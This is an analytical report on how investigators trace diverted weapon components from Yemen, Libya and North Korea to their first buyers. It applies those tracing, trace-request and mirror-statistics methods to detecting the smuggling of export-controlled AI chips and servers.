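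The other engine came from a Sammad, a larger drone with an estimated range of up to 1,500 kilometres, which UAE forces captured in June 2018. Conflict Armament Research's *Evolution of UAVs employed by Houthi forces in Yemen* describes it as a German engine made by 3W. Somebody had ground off the markings, and 3W told CAR that it had too little information to confirm the supply chain. The UN panel on Yemen recovered the serial number and found that the engine was one of 21 that 3W had exported in June 2015 to Eurowings Aviation and Consultancy, a company in Athens. The engines then went to a company in Iran, in violation of German law. The serial number allowed the panel to name two successive holders, which investigators could not do by comparing gyroscopes. The panel's trace does not document how the engine got from Iran to Yemen.

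### The Japanese component

The widest comparison links a war in the Gulf with one in Europe. In 2019 the UN panel examined drones with triangular, or delta, wings that had attacked Saudi Arabia, and recorded a Japanese-made component in them. In 2023 CAR found a Japanese component in the wreck of a Shahed 136, which has the same wing shape, in Ukraine. Hayes and CAR describe how the investigators then connected the two:

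1. CAR asked the manufacturer about the part from Ukraine, and the manufacturer confirmed that it was the same model as the one in the drones of 2019.
2. With the manufacturer's help, CAR established that the components belonged to the same production batch.
3. The manufacturer had sent that batch in 2017 to a company in Hong Kong, with an electronics firm in China as the stated end user.

Several governments have since sanctioned the Hong Kong company, but it was not under sanctions in 2017, so the original sale may have been lawful.

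A batch match is only as informative as the list of customers behind it. Suppose that a manufacturer splits a batch among *k* buyers, who take the shares *s*₁, *s*₂, … *s*ₖ. If two parts from that batch reach two weapons independently, the probability that both passed through the same buyer is

*P* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ².

*P* is 10% with ten equal buyers, 65% if one buyer took 80% and four others took 5% each, and 100% if one buyer took everything. Hayes and CAR mention only one recipient, so both components very probably passed through the Hong Kong company, but they may have gone on to different customers. The company could have supplied one Iranian drone programme over several years, or sold the parts to a trader who resold them to several others.

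Both parts ended up in attack drones with the same delta-wing design, which makes the simpler explanation more likely. But the dates limit what we can infer from the match about recent supply. A part shipped in 2017 could have been in an Iranian storeroom for years before somebody fitted it, whereas the converter reached Ukraine within months of its manufacture.

The match is also evidence of who built the drones, not necessarily of who launched them. The Houthis claimed one of the 2019 attacks, on Abqaiq and Khurays on 14 September, but according to Crisis Group, the UN panel thought they were unlikely to be responsible because the weapons lacked the range.

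The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen withdrew its *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2020) and reissued it in April 2020. It had to correct its account of its own inquiries because one of its letters to a government had never arrived. When a government doesn't answer a trace request, it may not have received the request. The corrigendum to the report lists the changes, including one to a figure in the annex on the delta-wing drones.

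### From imported drones to local production

A design match was good evidence of import in 2017, when the Houthis had little record of building drones, but it has become weaker evidence since. In July 2018 CAR examined an eighth Qasef-1. Its engine and internal parts mostly matched those of the first seven, but its frame included crudely moulded fibreglass, and its body parts had matching handwritten numbers instead of a serial-number plate. CAR suspected that the Houthis had made the frame themselves, since an airframe is harder to smuggle than small electronics. The drone also had one extra part, a genuine voltage regulator. Its maker, STMicroelectronics, could date the shipment to October or November 2009 but had kept no record of the recipient.

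By 2021, the UN panel believed that Houthi drones in general were made in Yemen with commercial engines, propellers and servo actuators from abroad (UN Panel of Experts on Yemen, 2021). This is consistent with CAR's finding about the first Qasef-1s, because the Houthis could have imported complete drones in 2016 and learned to build similar ones a few years later.

Missiles are harder to build, and investigators have continued to find imported ones. A disassembled Quds-1 cruise missile, serial number MC79042, was among the weapons seized from a dhow, a small cargo vessel. According to the Washington Institute, a label in Farsi recorded that the missile's electronics had passed a test at an Iranian facility on 8 February 2019. A test label is better evidence of a missile's origin than its shape, because someone copying the design has no reason to copy the factory's label. The US Defense Intelligence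 Agency has relied more on shape. Its report *Seized At Sea* (2024) compares photographs of weapons seized on 11 and 28 January 2024 with missiles that Iran has put on display, and concludes that the resemblance "strongly" indicates Iranian origin.

### Seizures and findings of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Yemeni forces stopped a dhow from Djibouti carrying more than 750 tons of munitions and equipment for the Houthis. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025) notes manuals in Farsi among the cargo, but says only that several of the missiles had characteristics "similar to" those of Iranian weapons. The panel had not yet inspected the shipment and had no arms expert. The Secretary-General appointed its fifth member only in September, after it had delivered its report. In mid-August, 55 of the panel's 87 letters to governments, companies and other organisations were still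 unanswered.

Conflict Armament Research (CAR) inspected components from the seizure, and its *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* covers more than 800 parts from seizures in 2024 and 2025. The parts came in kits for at least a dozen weapon systems, ten of them missiles, with coded labels showing which system each part belonged to. The labels used Iranian names. One anti-aircraft missile, for example, was marked "358", its Iranian designation, rather than "Saqr", its Houthi name (The Jerusalem Post). CAR thinks the labels were probably assembly instructions. Some electronic components were less than two years old.

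The components carried brands from at least 16 countries and territories, and CAR could link only 5% of the components to Iranian production. As with the Kharkiv missile, the brands are a poor guide to who assembled the kits. The labels are more direct evidence. The Yemeni force that seized the cargo is an enemy of the Houthis and could have forged the labels, but it would also have had to obtain hundreds of matching parts for the right missiles.

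DLE-brand engines also reappeared on 17 January 2025, when Yemeni customs officers found five of them, with five drone flight controllers, in a consignment from China declared as fabric. The Houthis' suppliers were evidently still using the brand more than eight years after Mile HaoXiang had told CAR that it could not say who bought its engines.

CAR's latest findings suggest that the Houthis are moving beyond kits. In July 2026, Yemen's government published details of two shipments from China that it had intercepted on their way to the Houthi port of Hodeidah. CAR concluded that the parts could go into a version of Iran's Kheibar Shekan, a ballistic missile with a range of about 2,000 kilometres. CAR's analyst Fabian Hinz said that nobody could have produced such specific parts without design information about the missile (Metz, 2026, *Yemen's Houthis look to build ballistic missiles with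 more Chinese supplies*). If the Houthis built a missile this way, it would look Iranian without having come from Iran. Investigators would still have good evidence that Iranian designs had reached Yemen, but less reason to infer that Iran had shipped the weapon.

The UN panel's most recent findings similarly say that the challenge now also includes limiting the supply of commercial parts, which are harder to trace than finished weapons (وكالة خبر للأنباء (2026), in Arabic, *تقرير فريق الخبراء الأممي*). On 12 November 2026 the Security Council moved to cut off the components and chemicals that the Houthis use for drones and missiles (Kossaify (2026), *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile*). It also extended the panel's mandate to December 2027 and asked for the panel to grow from four members to six (Xinhua (2026), *UN Security Council reauthorizes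 Yemen sanctions*).

### Libya and the Javelins at Gharyan

In June 2019, forces loyal to Libya's UN-recognised government in Tripoli captured the town of Gharyan from the army of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east. In an abandoned compound they found four Javelins, American guided anti-tank missiles fired from the shoulder.

The New York Times first reported that markings on the Javelin missiles' shipping containers pointed to a 2008 sale to the UAE, one of Haftar's backers. The UAE denied the missiles were its own. American officials then established from the missiles' serial numbers and other information that the United States had sold them to France, which had bought about 260 Javelins in 2010. A container can easily end up with different contents, so its markings are much weaker evidence than a number on the missile itself.

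France accepted that the missiles were its own. Its armed forces ministry said they had been meant to protect a French unit doing intelligence and counter-terrorism work in Libya. The ministry said the missiles were damaged and unusable, and were in temporary storage awaiting destruction. It denied having transferred them to any local force.

The serial numbers identify the first buyer of the missiles but don't show what happened to them between the French depot and the compound, so they are consistent with both France's account and a deliberate gift to Haftar. To test France's account, an investigator would need the unit's inventory, a damage report, or a destruction order dated before the discovery. The condition of the missiles could also help, since France would be unlikely to give an ally weapons that don't work.

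The manufacturing state has also used its records to identify the first buyer of much simpler goods. In 2011 Swiss journalists found Swiss-made rifle ammunition in the hands of Libyan rebels. The Swiss authorities confirmed that the manufacturer had exported it to Qatar in 2009, on condition that Qatar did not pass it on. Qatar told them that the transfer had been a mistake. As with the Javelins, the first buyer admitted the purchase but denied intending what happened afterwards.

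A weapon's design can occasionally also identify its buyer. In its December 2019 report, the UN panel on Libya examined images of a Pantsir S-1, a Russian air-defence missile system, with Haftar's forces. Russia normally mounts the Pantsir on a Russian truck, but this one was on a German-made MAN truck, a combination that only the UAE was known to use. The panel could therefore attribute the system to the UAE without a readable serial number. This method works only while no other customer has the same version.

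### What each kind of match can prove

| Match | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design | Qasef-1 and Iranian Ababil-II drones | The builders had the same plans, or copied a finished example | Who built the item, and when |
| Nearby serial numbers | V10 gyroscopes in Yemen and Iraq | One manufacturer probably made the items in the same production run | Whether they had the same buyer |
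| Same batch | Japanese component in the drones of 2019 and 2023 | Both parts passed through one buyer, if that buyer took the whole batch | Who held the parts afterwards |
| Exact serial number in sales records | Javelins at Gharyan | Who first bought that item | How it left the buyer's hands |

The alternative explanations are more plausible for some of these matches than for others. Capture is an obvious alternative explanation for a serial-number match, because a weapon taken in battle still has the number that links it to its first buyer. In Iraq, Islamic State had captured the Ababil-3 that contained the eighth gyroscope. If investigators had found that drone in an Islamic State depot without knowing its history, they might have concluded that Iran was arming its enemy. Capture is a poor explanation for the six Qasef-1s on the truck, because they were partly assembled and came from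 the same production line as a drone recovered elsewhere.

*Resale* is harder to rule out, because the drones would carry the same markings if Iran had sold them to a middleman who supplied the Houthis without its approval. It becomes less plausible as the shipments continue. A corrupt officer or a dealer could have supplied a single drone, but ten years of weapons, including new missile types and assembly instructions, would be difficult to supply without the knowledge of the state that makes them. Whether this is enough to hold Iran legally responsible is a separate question.

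Copying makes a design match unreliable as evidence of origin but has little effect on the other kinds of match. A workshop can reproduce the shape of a Qasef-1, as the fibreglass frame of 2018 suggests, but it cannot make a genuine Japanese component part of a batch that went to Hong Kong. It could invent a serial number with the right prefix, but an investigator could expose the fake by asking the real manufacturer. Investigators could not do this for the drones because Iran, the suspected supplier, held the records.

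### Which match an AI chip allows

AI chips are most like the Javelins, because an investigator can ask about a single unit by its serial number. But the US government had approved the sale of the Javelins and knew France had received them, whereas Nvidia may know only the first of several buyers.

A design match adds almost nothing for an H100, because Nvidia is already known to have designed it and is not usually the suspect. Copying is also the least likely of the three explanations, because a group that can mould a fibreglass wing cannot manufacture an advanced processor. A dealer can, however, put a false label on a cheaper chip.

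The comparisons from Yemen could still help when sellers do not answer. If inspectors found servers with neighbouring serial numbers in two Chinese data centres, they would have reason to suspect that the servers came from the same order, before they knew who had placed it. An order for several hundred servers is large enough to leave such a pattern. As with the gyroscopes, the inspectors would need to know how the manufacturer assigns serial numbers and how many customers shared the production run.

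Resale will be the most important explanation for chips, and the first buyer may have done nothing wrong. Data centres sell old equipment and discard boards that have failed. A company whose H100 turned up in China could say, much as France did, that the board was broken and waiting to be scrapped. An investigator could check this only if the company had recorded the serial number when the board failed and could show who took it away.

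## Why traces stop at distributors and brokers

A trace can go only as far as the last company that recorded its customer's name and is willing to disclose it. For weapon components, this is often a distributor, reseller or broker. Manufacturers generally know whom they sold to, but many sell small parts through intermediaries. Each further sale adds another company whose records an investigator cannot see without its consent.

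### How a trace request works

A trace is meant to establish when and where an item left the hands of an authorised holder, according to Conflict Armament Research's *A Case For Tracing*. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Conflict Armament Research photographs the item, records its markings and collects any accompanying documents, such as packing lists and bills of lading (a carrier's receipts for goods).
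2. Analysts at Conflict Armament Research check the case for inconsistencies and decide whether it needs a formal trace.
3. CAR sends the markings, photographs and background to the manufacturer, or to a government involved in the transfer, and asks who first received the item. Manufacturers get 28 days to respond, as CAR explained in Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Industry Cooperation in Arms Supply Tracing*.
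4. If the manufacturer names a customer, CAR puts the same question to that customer, and so on down the chain until a holder has no record, refuses, does not reply or no longer exists.

Every step can fail. If the first holder gives a usable answer with probability *r*₁, the second with probability *r*₂ and so on, the chance of getting past all *m* holders is

*R* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₘ.

If each holder answers half the time, an investigator gets past three of them in one case out of eight. Even if each answers 80% of the time, the investigator gets past five in only about a third of cases. Response rates probably fall towards the end of the chain, because the companies closest to the diversion have the most to hide.

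### Who answers

Between February 2022 and April 2025, CAR sent manufacturers more than 1,500 trace requests about items from missiles and drones recovered in Ukraine. CAR and Hayes do not say how many requests the manufacturers answered, but US Senate investigators obtained figures for four American chipmakers. The table draws on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024).

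| Company | Requests | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | 16 in November 2023, 7 in late March 2024 | Answered the first group on 7 March 2024 and the second in early June |
| Intel | Total unclear | Answered 31, taking between 1 and 14 months; more than two thirds took at least 6 months |
| Texas Instruments | More than 100 since August 2022 | Had sent CAR no findings by 18 July 2024 |
| Analog Devices | 20 since the 2022 invasion | Had not engaged with CAR by March 2024 |

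Even AMD, the quickest of the four, took far longer than 28 days to reply, but its answers gave the date of manufacture and, where AMD had the information, the shipping date, the distributor and the intended end user. Intel once answered a question about distributors by referring CAR to the list on its public website, which contained nothing about the part in question.

Some of the difference may come from the products, since AMD mainly sells processors, while Texas Instruments and Analog Devices sell vast numbers of cheap analogue parts. A Texas Instruments executive told the senators that tracing raised confidentiality problems because the parts "are sold and re-sold multiple times", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Chipmakers Say They're Improving Their Ability to Review Products* (2024). But the companies' willingness to cooperate clearly mattered too. Texas Instruments began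 substantive work on the requests only after the subcommittee announced a hearing with a CAR witness. Analog Devices contacted CAR in July 2024, after learning that the US government regarded CAR as a trusted partner.

The North Korea panel's 2014 report records 32 responses to 64 requests, but many of the requests were recent. An annex to the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2014) lists 42 letters to governments. Governments had answered 24 of them, 5 replies were overdue and 13 were not yet due, so the response rate among letters that were due was 83%. If these 42 letters were among the 64 requests, the other 22 went to companies and individuals, who had sent only 8 replies. Some of those 22 may also have been recent, but the gap suggests that governments were much more likely to reply than the firms that held the sales records.

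### Many supply chains, few distributors

A trace that stops at a distributor can still be useful when combined with others. CAR and Hayes report that many investigations, covering hundreds of supply chains for parts from different manufacturers, led to "just a handful of large distributors". CAR found this pattern by comparing the manufacturers' answers and looking for recurring names.

A distributor's repeated appearance in traces is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than it may seem. A distributor that handles 30% of the legitimate trade in a part should appear in about 30% of the traces even if it is as careful as its competitors. Only a higher share would be suspicious, and CAR has not published the shares. Still, these companies are a good place to tighten checks, because one distributor's records may be relevant to dozens of open traces.

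Distributors often lack the information they need to spot a suspicious order. Hayes says the manufacturer often has it but typically does not pass it on. British law, for instance, controls certain aircraft parts only for export to Iran. A company that never sells to Iran has no reason to record that control, so its customers can't see it and can later plead ignorance. Manufacturers also do little to check their distributors. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Intel and Texas Instruments did not routinely audit their distributors' export controls, and that neither AMD nor Analog Devices audited all of its distributors every year.

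### European parts in North Korean missiles

CAR traced two components from North Korean missiles further than usual because the manufacturer cooperated. In 2024 its teams examined electronics from the navigation systems of three KN-23 or KN-24 missiles used against Ukraine, one in March and two in September. A company in the EU had made two of the components, and CAR and Hayes report that it had legally exported them, in several consignments, to a distributor in Hong Kong. The company made one in November 2017 and the other in March 2021, and sent each the following month.

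CAR's chart of the trade shows a logistics provider in Hong Kong as the first custodian, followed by three companies in China that are listed as the end users. CAR calls them Wholesalers A, B and C, and the trace stops with them. Listing a wholesaler as an end user is a warning sign, because wholesalers buy goods to resell them. Whoever accepted that entry on the paperwork had not learned who would use the components.

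CAR found further reasons to look at two of the wholesalers. Wholesaler A had taken part in China–North Korea trade shows since at least 2009, and former North Korean leader Kim Jong Il reportedly visited it in the mid-2000s. Wholesaler B was a customer for the components found in March and for those found in September.

The repeated name helps because the March trace alone produced only three candidates. If *n* companies bought these parts from the Hong Kong distributor in similar quantities, and the two cases were unrelated, the chance that a given customer in the September trace was also among the three from March would be 3/*n*, which is 30% for 10 customers and 5% for 60. But if Wholesaler B bought half of everything the distributor sold, it would appear in many traces whatever it did with the goods. CAR gives neither the number of customers nor their shares, so the repetition is a good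 reason to investigate Wholesaler B but not proof of wrongdoing.

The two leads also point to different companies, since Wholesaler A has the known connection with North Korea but Wholesaler B is the one that appears repeatedly. CAR has published no evidence that either sent the components to North Korea, and each could have sold them to another trader. About three to seven years passed between the manufacturer's shipments and CAR's examination of the missiles, which leaves plenty of time for further sales. There is also no proof that the Hong Kong distributor knew where the goods would end up. In its cases involving China and Hong Kong, CAR found no evidence that the authorities there knew of or took part in the transactions.

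### Why the records run out

In January 2025 CAR traced a signal relay from another North Korean missile to a manufacturer in the EU. The manufacturer said it could not track the relays because it mass-produces them without serial numbers, many civilian industries use them, and several distribution partners sell them. It cannot see later sales, including those online.

Without serial numbers, the number of possible holders multiplies at each sale. If a batch goes to 5 distributors, each distributor supplies 20 resellers, and each reseller has 10 customers, 1,000 final customers could have received the part. Pooled stock makes the problem worse. If a warehouse shelves several deliveries of the same model together and records only the model and quantity of each sale, its records don't show which customers received a given batch, so an investigator has to consider everyone who bought that model.

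Online shops may hold very little information about their customers. When BIS asked Texas Instruments about purchases by a suspected supplier to Russia, the company could provide only the declarations from its website, where the buyer had ticked a box to confirm that the purchase was not for a military user or purpose. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, Texas Instruments did not appear to ask online customers to name the end user. Manufacturers can reduce this risk. After an internal review, Analog Devices banned resale on the open market and on third-party websites, and set up a team to look for suspicious patterns in its sales data.

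A named buyer may also be a company set up just to make the purchase. CAR and Hayes note that a Hong Kong company needs no physical office there and its ultimate owner can live elsewhere. An investigator who reaches such a company may find nobody to question, and its owners can replace it cheaply if a government sanctions it. ICIJ's *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026) describes an advocacy group's research, which found that traders not yet sanctioned by any government enabled hundreds of Western components to reach the battlefield in Ukraine.

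A false end user is harder to spot when the company is real and the stated purpose is plausible. For example, the UN panel found that Glocom, a supposedly Malaysian communications firm, was a front for a company in Pyongyang. In such cases, the seller's records of the sale would be complete and accurate except for the identity of the buyer.

Old records may no longer exist. US export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years. Under such a rule, the European manufacturer could have discarded its papers for the December 2017 shipment before CAR examined the first of the three missiles. Old records are a particular problem with weapons because their builders use parts from stock. The voltage regulator from a Houthi drone, for example, had left its maker almost nine years before CAR examined it.

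Finally, a company that has the record may withhold it. CAR is a private organisation, and even the Senate subcommittee only recommended that manufacturers answer trace requests promptly and thoroughly. The subcommittee compared chipmakers unfavourably with banks, which monitor money even though it is more interchangeable than chips. But the law requires banks to do this, and a transfer usually leaves a record at a regulated institution on each side. A reseller can hand over a box of chips without involving any regulated company.

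### How AI chips are sold

Nvidia's chips reach users directly, through server builders, or through distributors and resellers. According to Avellar and Grunewald, distributors such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics supply resellers and rarely deal with end customers. The table shows which company should be able to name the user if each seller keeps ordinary sales records.

| Route | What the companies should know | Questions to reach the first user |
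|---|---|---|
| Nvidia to a large cloud company | Nvidia knows the buyer | 1 |
| Nvidia to a server builder to a user | Nvidia knows the builder; the builder knows the user | 2 |
| Nvidia to a server builder to a distributor to a reseller to a user | Each company knows its own customer; only the reseller deals with the user | 4 |

By the earlier formula, if each company gives a usable answer 80% of the time, the investigator identifies the first user in 80% of direct sales but in only 41% of sales through a distributor and reseller. Any later resale adds more steps.

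Other records can help fill gaps. Carriers keep air waybills and bills of lading, and warehouses may keep receiving reports. Exporters electronically file the details of shipments leaving the United States. BIS, the customs service and the Census Bureau can consult these filings, but private investigators cannot, because the government keeps the filings confidential. The filings also would not cover a sale between two companies in Malaysia. The best records of what happens after delivery probably come from foreign data centres that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users". Unlike ordinary buyers, these data centres must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

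### Who is liable after a resale

Suppose a server builder sells a machine to a distributor, which sells it to a reseller in Malaysia, which sends it to China without a licence. Under the rules that Avellar and Grunewald summarise, Nvidia and the server builder are not responsible for the diversion unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended it. Knowledge includes awareness that diversion is highly probable. A seller must make inquiries when a transaction has warning signs, and cannot escape the rule by deliberately avoiding information.

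The reseller can be liable even though it is foreign, because US export law still applies to the goods abroad. BIS can impose a civil penalty on its own authority, but the Justice Department needs an indictment and usually an extradition to bring somebody to trial. Investigators may also need the reseller's records to build the case. Avellar and Grunewald think it may be impractical to trace chips through foreign companies without formal cooperation between governments.

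The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, an American research organisation that studies illicit trade, describes the exporter's duty more broadly, as a requirement to trace end users down the supply chain. It also finds that enforcement gaps remain among intermediaries and recommends stronger checks on them. In practice, the knowledge rule gives a seller a strong reason to examine its immediate customer but a weaker one to track the machine after that sale. Asking about later sales costs money and may turn up facts the seller would have to act on.

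Contracts can require more of distributors and resellers than the law does. Dell has said it may drop those that break export rules, according to TechRadar's *China somehow got its hands on advanced Nvidia chips, despite the sanctions*. This threat works only if Dell finds out about the breach, so it would be useful for such contracts to also require distributors and resellers to keep serial-number records and answer trace requests.

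### Which dead ends remain for AI servers

If each seller recorded serial numbers at the time of sale, investigators should be able to trace a particular server without the list of suspects growing at each sale. Pooled stock would not prevent this, because two servers of the same model have different serial numbers. The trace would still depend on each company in the chain answering investigators' questions.

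The price of a server also weakens the argument that tracing costs too much. Hayes points out that thorough checks are unattractive to companies selling small quantities of cheap components. If checking a buyer cost $500, that would be half the value of an order for 200 five-dollar parts, but less than 0.2% of the price of a $300,000 server. Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report* nevertheless says it is too expensive for a manufacturer to follow products to their end users. This is convincing for components, but for servers, getting access to other companies' records is a bigger obstacle than the cost of checking them.

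The number of machines is manageable too. The research group Epoch AI puts allegations of diverted or missing chips at almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, the computing capacity of about 37,500 servers with eight H100s each. A large order may include hundreds of servers, so an investigator who traces a few from each order could learn the route of many others.

Lost records will become a serious problem for tracing, though they are not one yet. A company that exported an H100 in December 2022 may be allowed to discard its records in December 2027, when the chip could still be running. Regulators could prevent this by requiring companies to keep records for the life of the hardware. Online resale is also likely to become a bigger obstacle as data centres replace their first H100s and sell them second-hand, often to buyers who have no relationship with the original seller.

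Newly formed companies and false end users remain a problem however much a component costs. C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were included in much larger contracts and passed through companies without credentials. An investigator who started from Nvidia's records might never have reached those companies.

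C4ADS started from the buyer's end, with Chinese government records of what the institutions had bought. Such records can identify a buyer, and sometimes its immediate supplier, without cooperation from anyone in the supply chain. An investigator who also had the serial numbers could follow sales records from Nvidia toward the buyer, which might leave only one or two companies in between unidentified. However, purchase records may not list serial numbers, and a buyer that expects scrutiny can stop publishing its records.

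## Finding transshipment in trade statistics

Investigators can use customs records when the companies in a supply chain won't help. An exporter normally declares goods when they leave one country, and an importer declares them again when they enter the next. If only one of these declarations is false, the two countries' figures disagree. *Mirror statistics* compare what one country reports exporting with what its partner reports importing. Investigators use them to look for transshipment hubs, which are trading centres that goods pass through on the way to another country.

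### The mirror gap

For one product in one period, the mirror gap is

*G* = *M* / (1 + *f*) − *X*

where *X* is what the exporting country reports sending to its partner, *M* is what the partner reports receiving, and *f* is the cost of freight and insurance as a share of the goods' value. The adjustment is necessary because most countries leave the cost of the journey out of their export figures but include it in their import figures. A positive gap means that the importing country recorded more than the exporting country did.

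Suppose country A makes servers, country H is a hub, and country D is under export controls. A sends $500 million of servers to H and, under licence, $100 million directly to D. Of the servers sent to H, $100 million stay there, $100 million go to lawful customers elsewhere, and $300 million go on to D. Exporters in H declare only $50 million of that $300 million, while importers in D declare all of it. Freight and insurance add 2%. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

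| Flow | Exporter reports | Importer reports | Importer's figure without freight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to H | 500 | 510 | 500 | 0 |
| A to D | 100 | 102 | 100 | 0 |
| H to D | 50 | 306 | 300 | 250 |

The gap of $250 million is the value of the servers that left H for D without an export declaration. If the importers in D had also concealed these servers, D would have reported only $51 million from H and there would have been no gap. An investigator could still detect the diversion by comparing H's trade figures with the servers in its data centres. H imported $500 million worth of servers and declared re-exports of $150 million, so $350 million worth should remain. If its data centres hold only $100 million worth, the same $250 million is missing.

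The first method therefore works best when goods are illegal to export but legal to import. AI chips have partly met this condition, since selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Importers there had less reason to hide the chips from customs than smugglers in Malaysia did. Beijing's own restrictions on Nvidia imports have since given Chinese buyers a reason to hide them too.

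### Innocent causes of a gap

Many customs offices record where imported goods were made, even if the goods last left from somewhere else. In the example, D might attribute all its servers to A. It would then report $408 million from A and nothing from H, which gives a gap of $300 million with A and minus $50 million with H. An investigator who looked only at the gap with A might suspect A's exporters, who had declared everything correctly. Adding the gaps for all partners removes this error, since the total is still $250 million, but the total doesn't show which route the goods took.

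Hubs cause another problem because they often publish re-exports separately from exports of their own products. A researcher who downloads only the figures for the hub's own products will find a large gap even in legitimate trade. Goods that only pass through a country in transit may not appear in its trade figures at all.

The freight adjustment can also create a gap. The International Monetary Fund has used 6% as a standard rate where it lacks better information, but AI servers are worth far more per kilogram than most goods. At $10 per kilogram, air freight for a 130-kilogram server costs $1,300, or about 0.4% of the server's $300,000 price. If an investigator applied the 6% rate to $500 million of these servers, the importer's adjusted figure would be about $26 million too low.

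Time lags matter most when trade is growing quickly. Servers that leave on 30 December and arrive on 2 January are counted in different years by the two countries, so an investigator should compare totals over several months. Misclassification is harder to deal with, since one customs officer may enter a machine as a computer and another as computer parts. Some governments also withhold the figures for a product that only one or two companies trade, because competitors could use them to work out those companies' sales. The trade in AI servers is concentrated enough for this to be a problem in a small country.

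Some customs offices confuse the two Koreas. Their official names are similar and their country codes are KP for the North and KR for the South, so one wrong letter can make a shipment to South Korea look like a breach of sanctions on North Korea. An investigator can test this explanation by checking whether South Korea recorded importing more of the product from the exporting country than that country reported sending there.

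### North Korea and Russia

North Korea publishes no trade statistics, so the UN panel of experts had to use figures from the country's trading partners. In December 2017 the Security Council banned sales of all industrial machinery and electrical equipment to North Korea. After that, any export of these goods to North Korea in a partner's figures was a possible violation, and the panel asked governments to explain such entries. Some replied that their customs offices had mistakenly used North Korea's country code for exports to South Korea.

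Partner data are of little use when both sides have reason to hide the trade. The panel's March 2020 report cited a member state's estimate that North Korea had exported 3.7 million tonnes of coal, worth about $370 million, between January and August 2019. The Council had banned all such exports, so buyers had good reason not to declare the coal as North Korean. The panel documented the trade with satellite images and ship-tracking data instead.

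Russia's suppliers had less need for secrecy after 2022, because many of the countries they traded through had not adopted the Western sanctions. According to a BIS document described by The New York Times in April 2023, Armenia imported 515% more chips and processors from the United States in 2022 than in 2021, and 212% more from the European Union. It then exported 97% of those products to Russia. Growth rates this high can start from a very small base, so the share sent on to Russia is better evidence that Armenia was acting as a hub, whatever the volume.

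*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), by researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics and their colleagues, used Russian customs records to put Russia's total imports of "battlefield goods" at about $8.8 billion for the first ten months of 2023, only about 10% less than before the sanctions. It defined these goods by the customs codes that Western governments consider most important to Russian weapons. Many of the goods also have civilian uses, so the figure is an upper limit on what reached the arms industry under these codes.

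### National totals and individual shipments

National totals can point investigators to a country, but to identify a company they need shipment-level records, the individual declarations that are added up to produce the totals. Commercial data companies sell access to these records, which often name the sender and recipient and describe the goods. Coverage is uneven because some countries release far more records than others.

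Conflict Armament Research (CAR) used such records to study KB Navis, the Russian firm that makes the SN-99, a satellite-navigation unit found in several types of Russian missile. KB Navis at first bought navigation equipment through a European subsidiary. Hayes and CAR report that its purchases in Europe stopped immediately after February 2022, while its trade in navigation equipment and microelectronics with one company in China grew significantly. Companies in China and Hong Kong had already supplied a significant share of its imports before the invasion, and that share rose further in 2023 and 2024.

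A country's share of a buyer's imports can rise even if the buyer has not replaced the suppliers it lost. If a firm bought $6 million of parts from China and $4 million from Europe, then lost its European suppliers, China's share would rise from 60% to 100% without any extra purchases. The evidence on KB Navis is stronger because CAR also found growth in the trade with a particular Chinese company. But that company may be reselling European parts, since a seller's location doesn't show where the parts were made.

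Trade data for another Russian firm show this kind of resale more directly. JSC Morion makes oscillators, components that keep time in electronic circuits, and CAR has found them in several Russian missiles. The United States sanctioned Morion in October 2024 and the EU followed in February 2025, but the company kept importing. Companies in Europe, North America and Asia sent the goods to a firm in China, which shipped them on to Russia, so European trade totals would have shown only exports to China. When CAR and Hayes wrote, the United States had sanctioned this intermediary but the EU had not.

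Shipment records can be just as specific about AI chips. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets NVIDIA GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) describes shipments of eight and sixteen Nvidia A100s, the model before the H100, from Etron Vietnam Technologies to Elb International in Hong Kong in July and October 2024. The two companies may belong to the same group. Elb is reportedly a subsidiary of Suzhou Etron Technologies, a manufacturer listed in Shanghai, and a trade association links the Vietnamese sender to a Chinese company that also uses the Etron name. The records give investigators a product, a quantity and two companies to question, but investigators would still have to check that the product description was accurate and that no licence covered the sale.

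C4ADS found 50 such shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The average value of $268,000 is close to the price of one AI server. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly, and a careful smuggler would leave a name like "H100" off a customs form. The sample therefore consists largely of shipments by people who were careless or did not think they needed to hide anything.

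### Customs codes for AI servers

Trade statistics sort goods by HS code, the customs number for a class of goods. The first six digits are standardized internationally, and no six-digit code is reserved for AI hardware. The same accelerator may fall under different codes depending on whether it is shipped as a chip, on a board or inside a server.

| HS code | Class of goods | AI hardware it may include | Other goods in the same class |
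|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units for computers | Complete AI servers | Ordinary servers and desktop computers |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Accelerator boards | Adapters and other add-on units |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Accelerator boards and server parts | Memory modules, motherboards and cases |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Accelerators not yet mounted on a board | Microcontrollers for cars and household appliances |

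The average price per machine can help separate expensive hardware from the rest. Suppose a country usually imports 10,000 ordinary servers a month at $8,000 each. If it also receives 500 AI servers at $300,000 each, the value of its imports rises from $80 million to $230 million, and the average price from $8,000 to about $21,900. The number of machines grows by only 5%, so an investigator who looked at quantities alone would probably miss the change.

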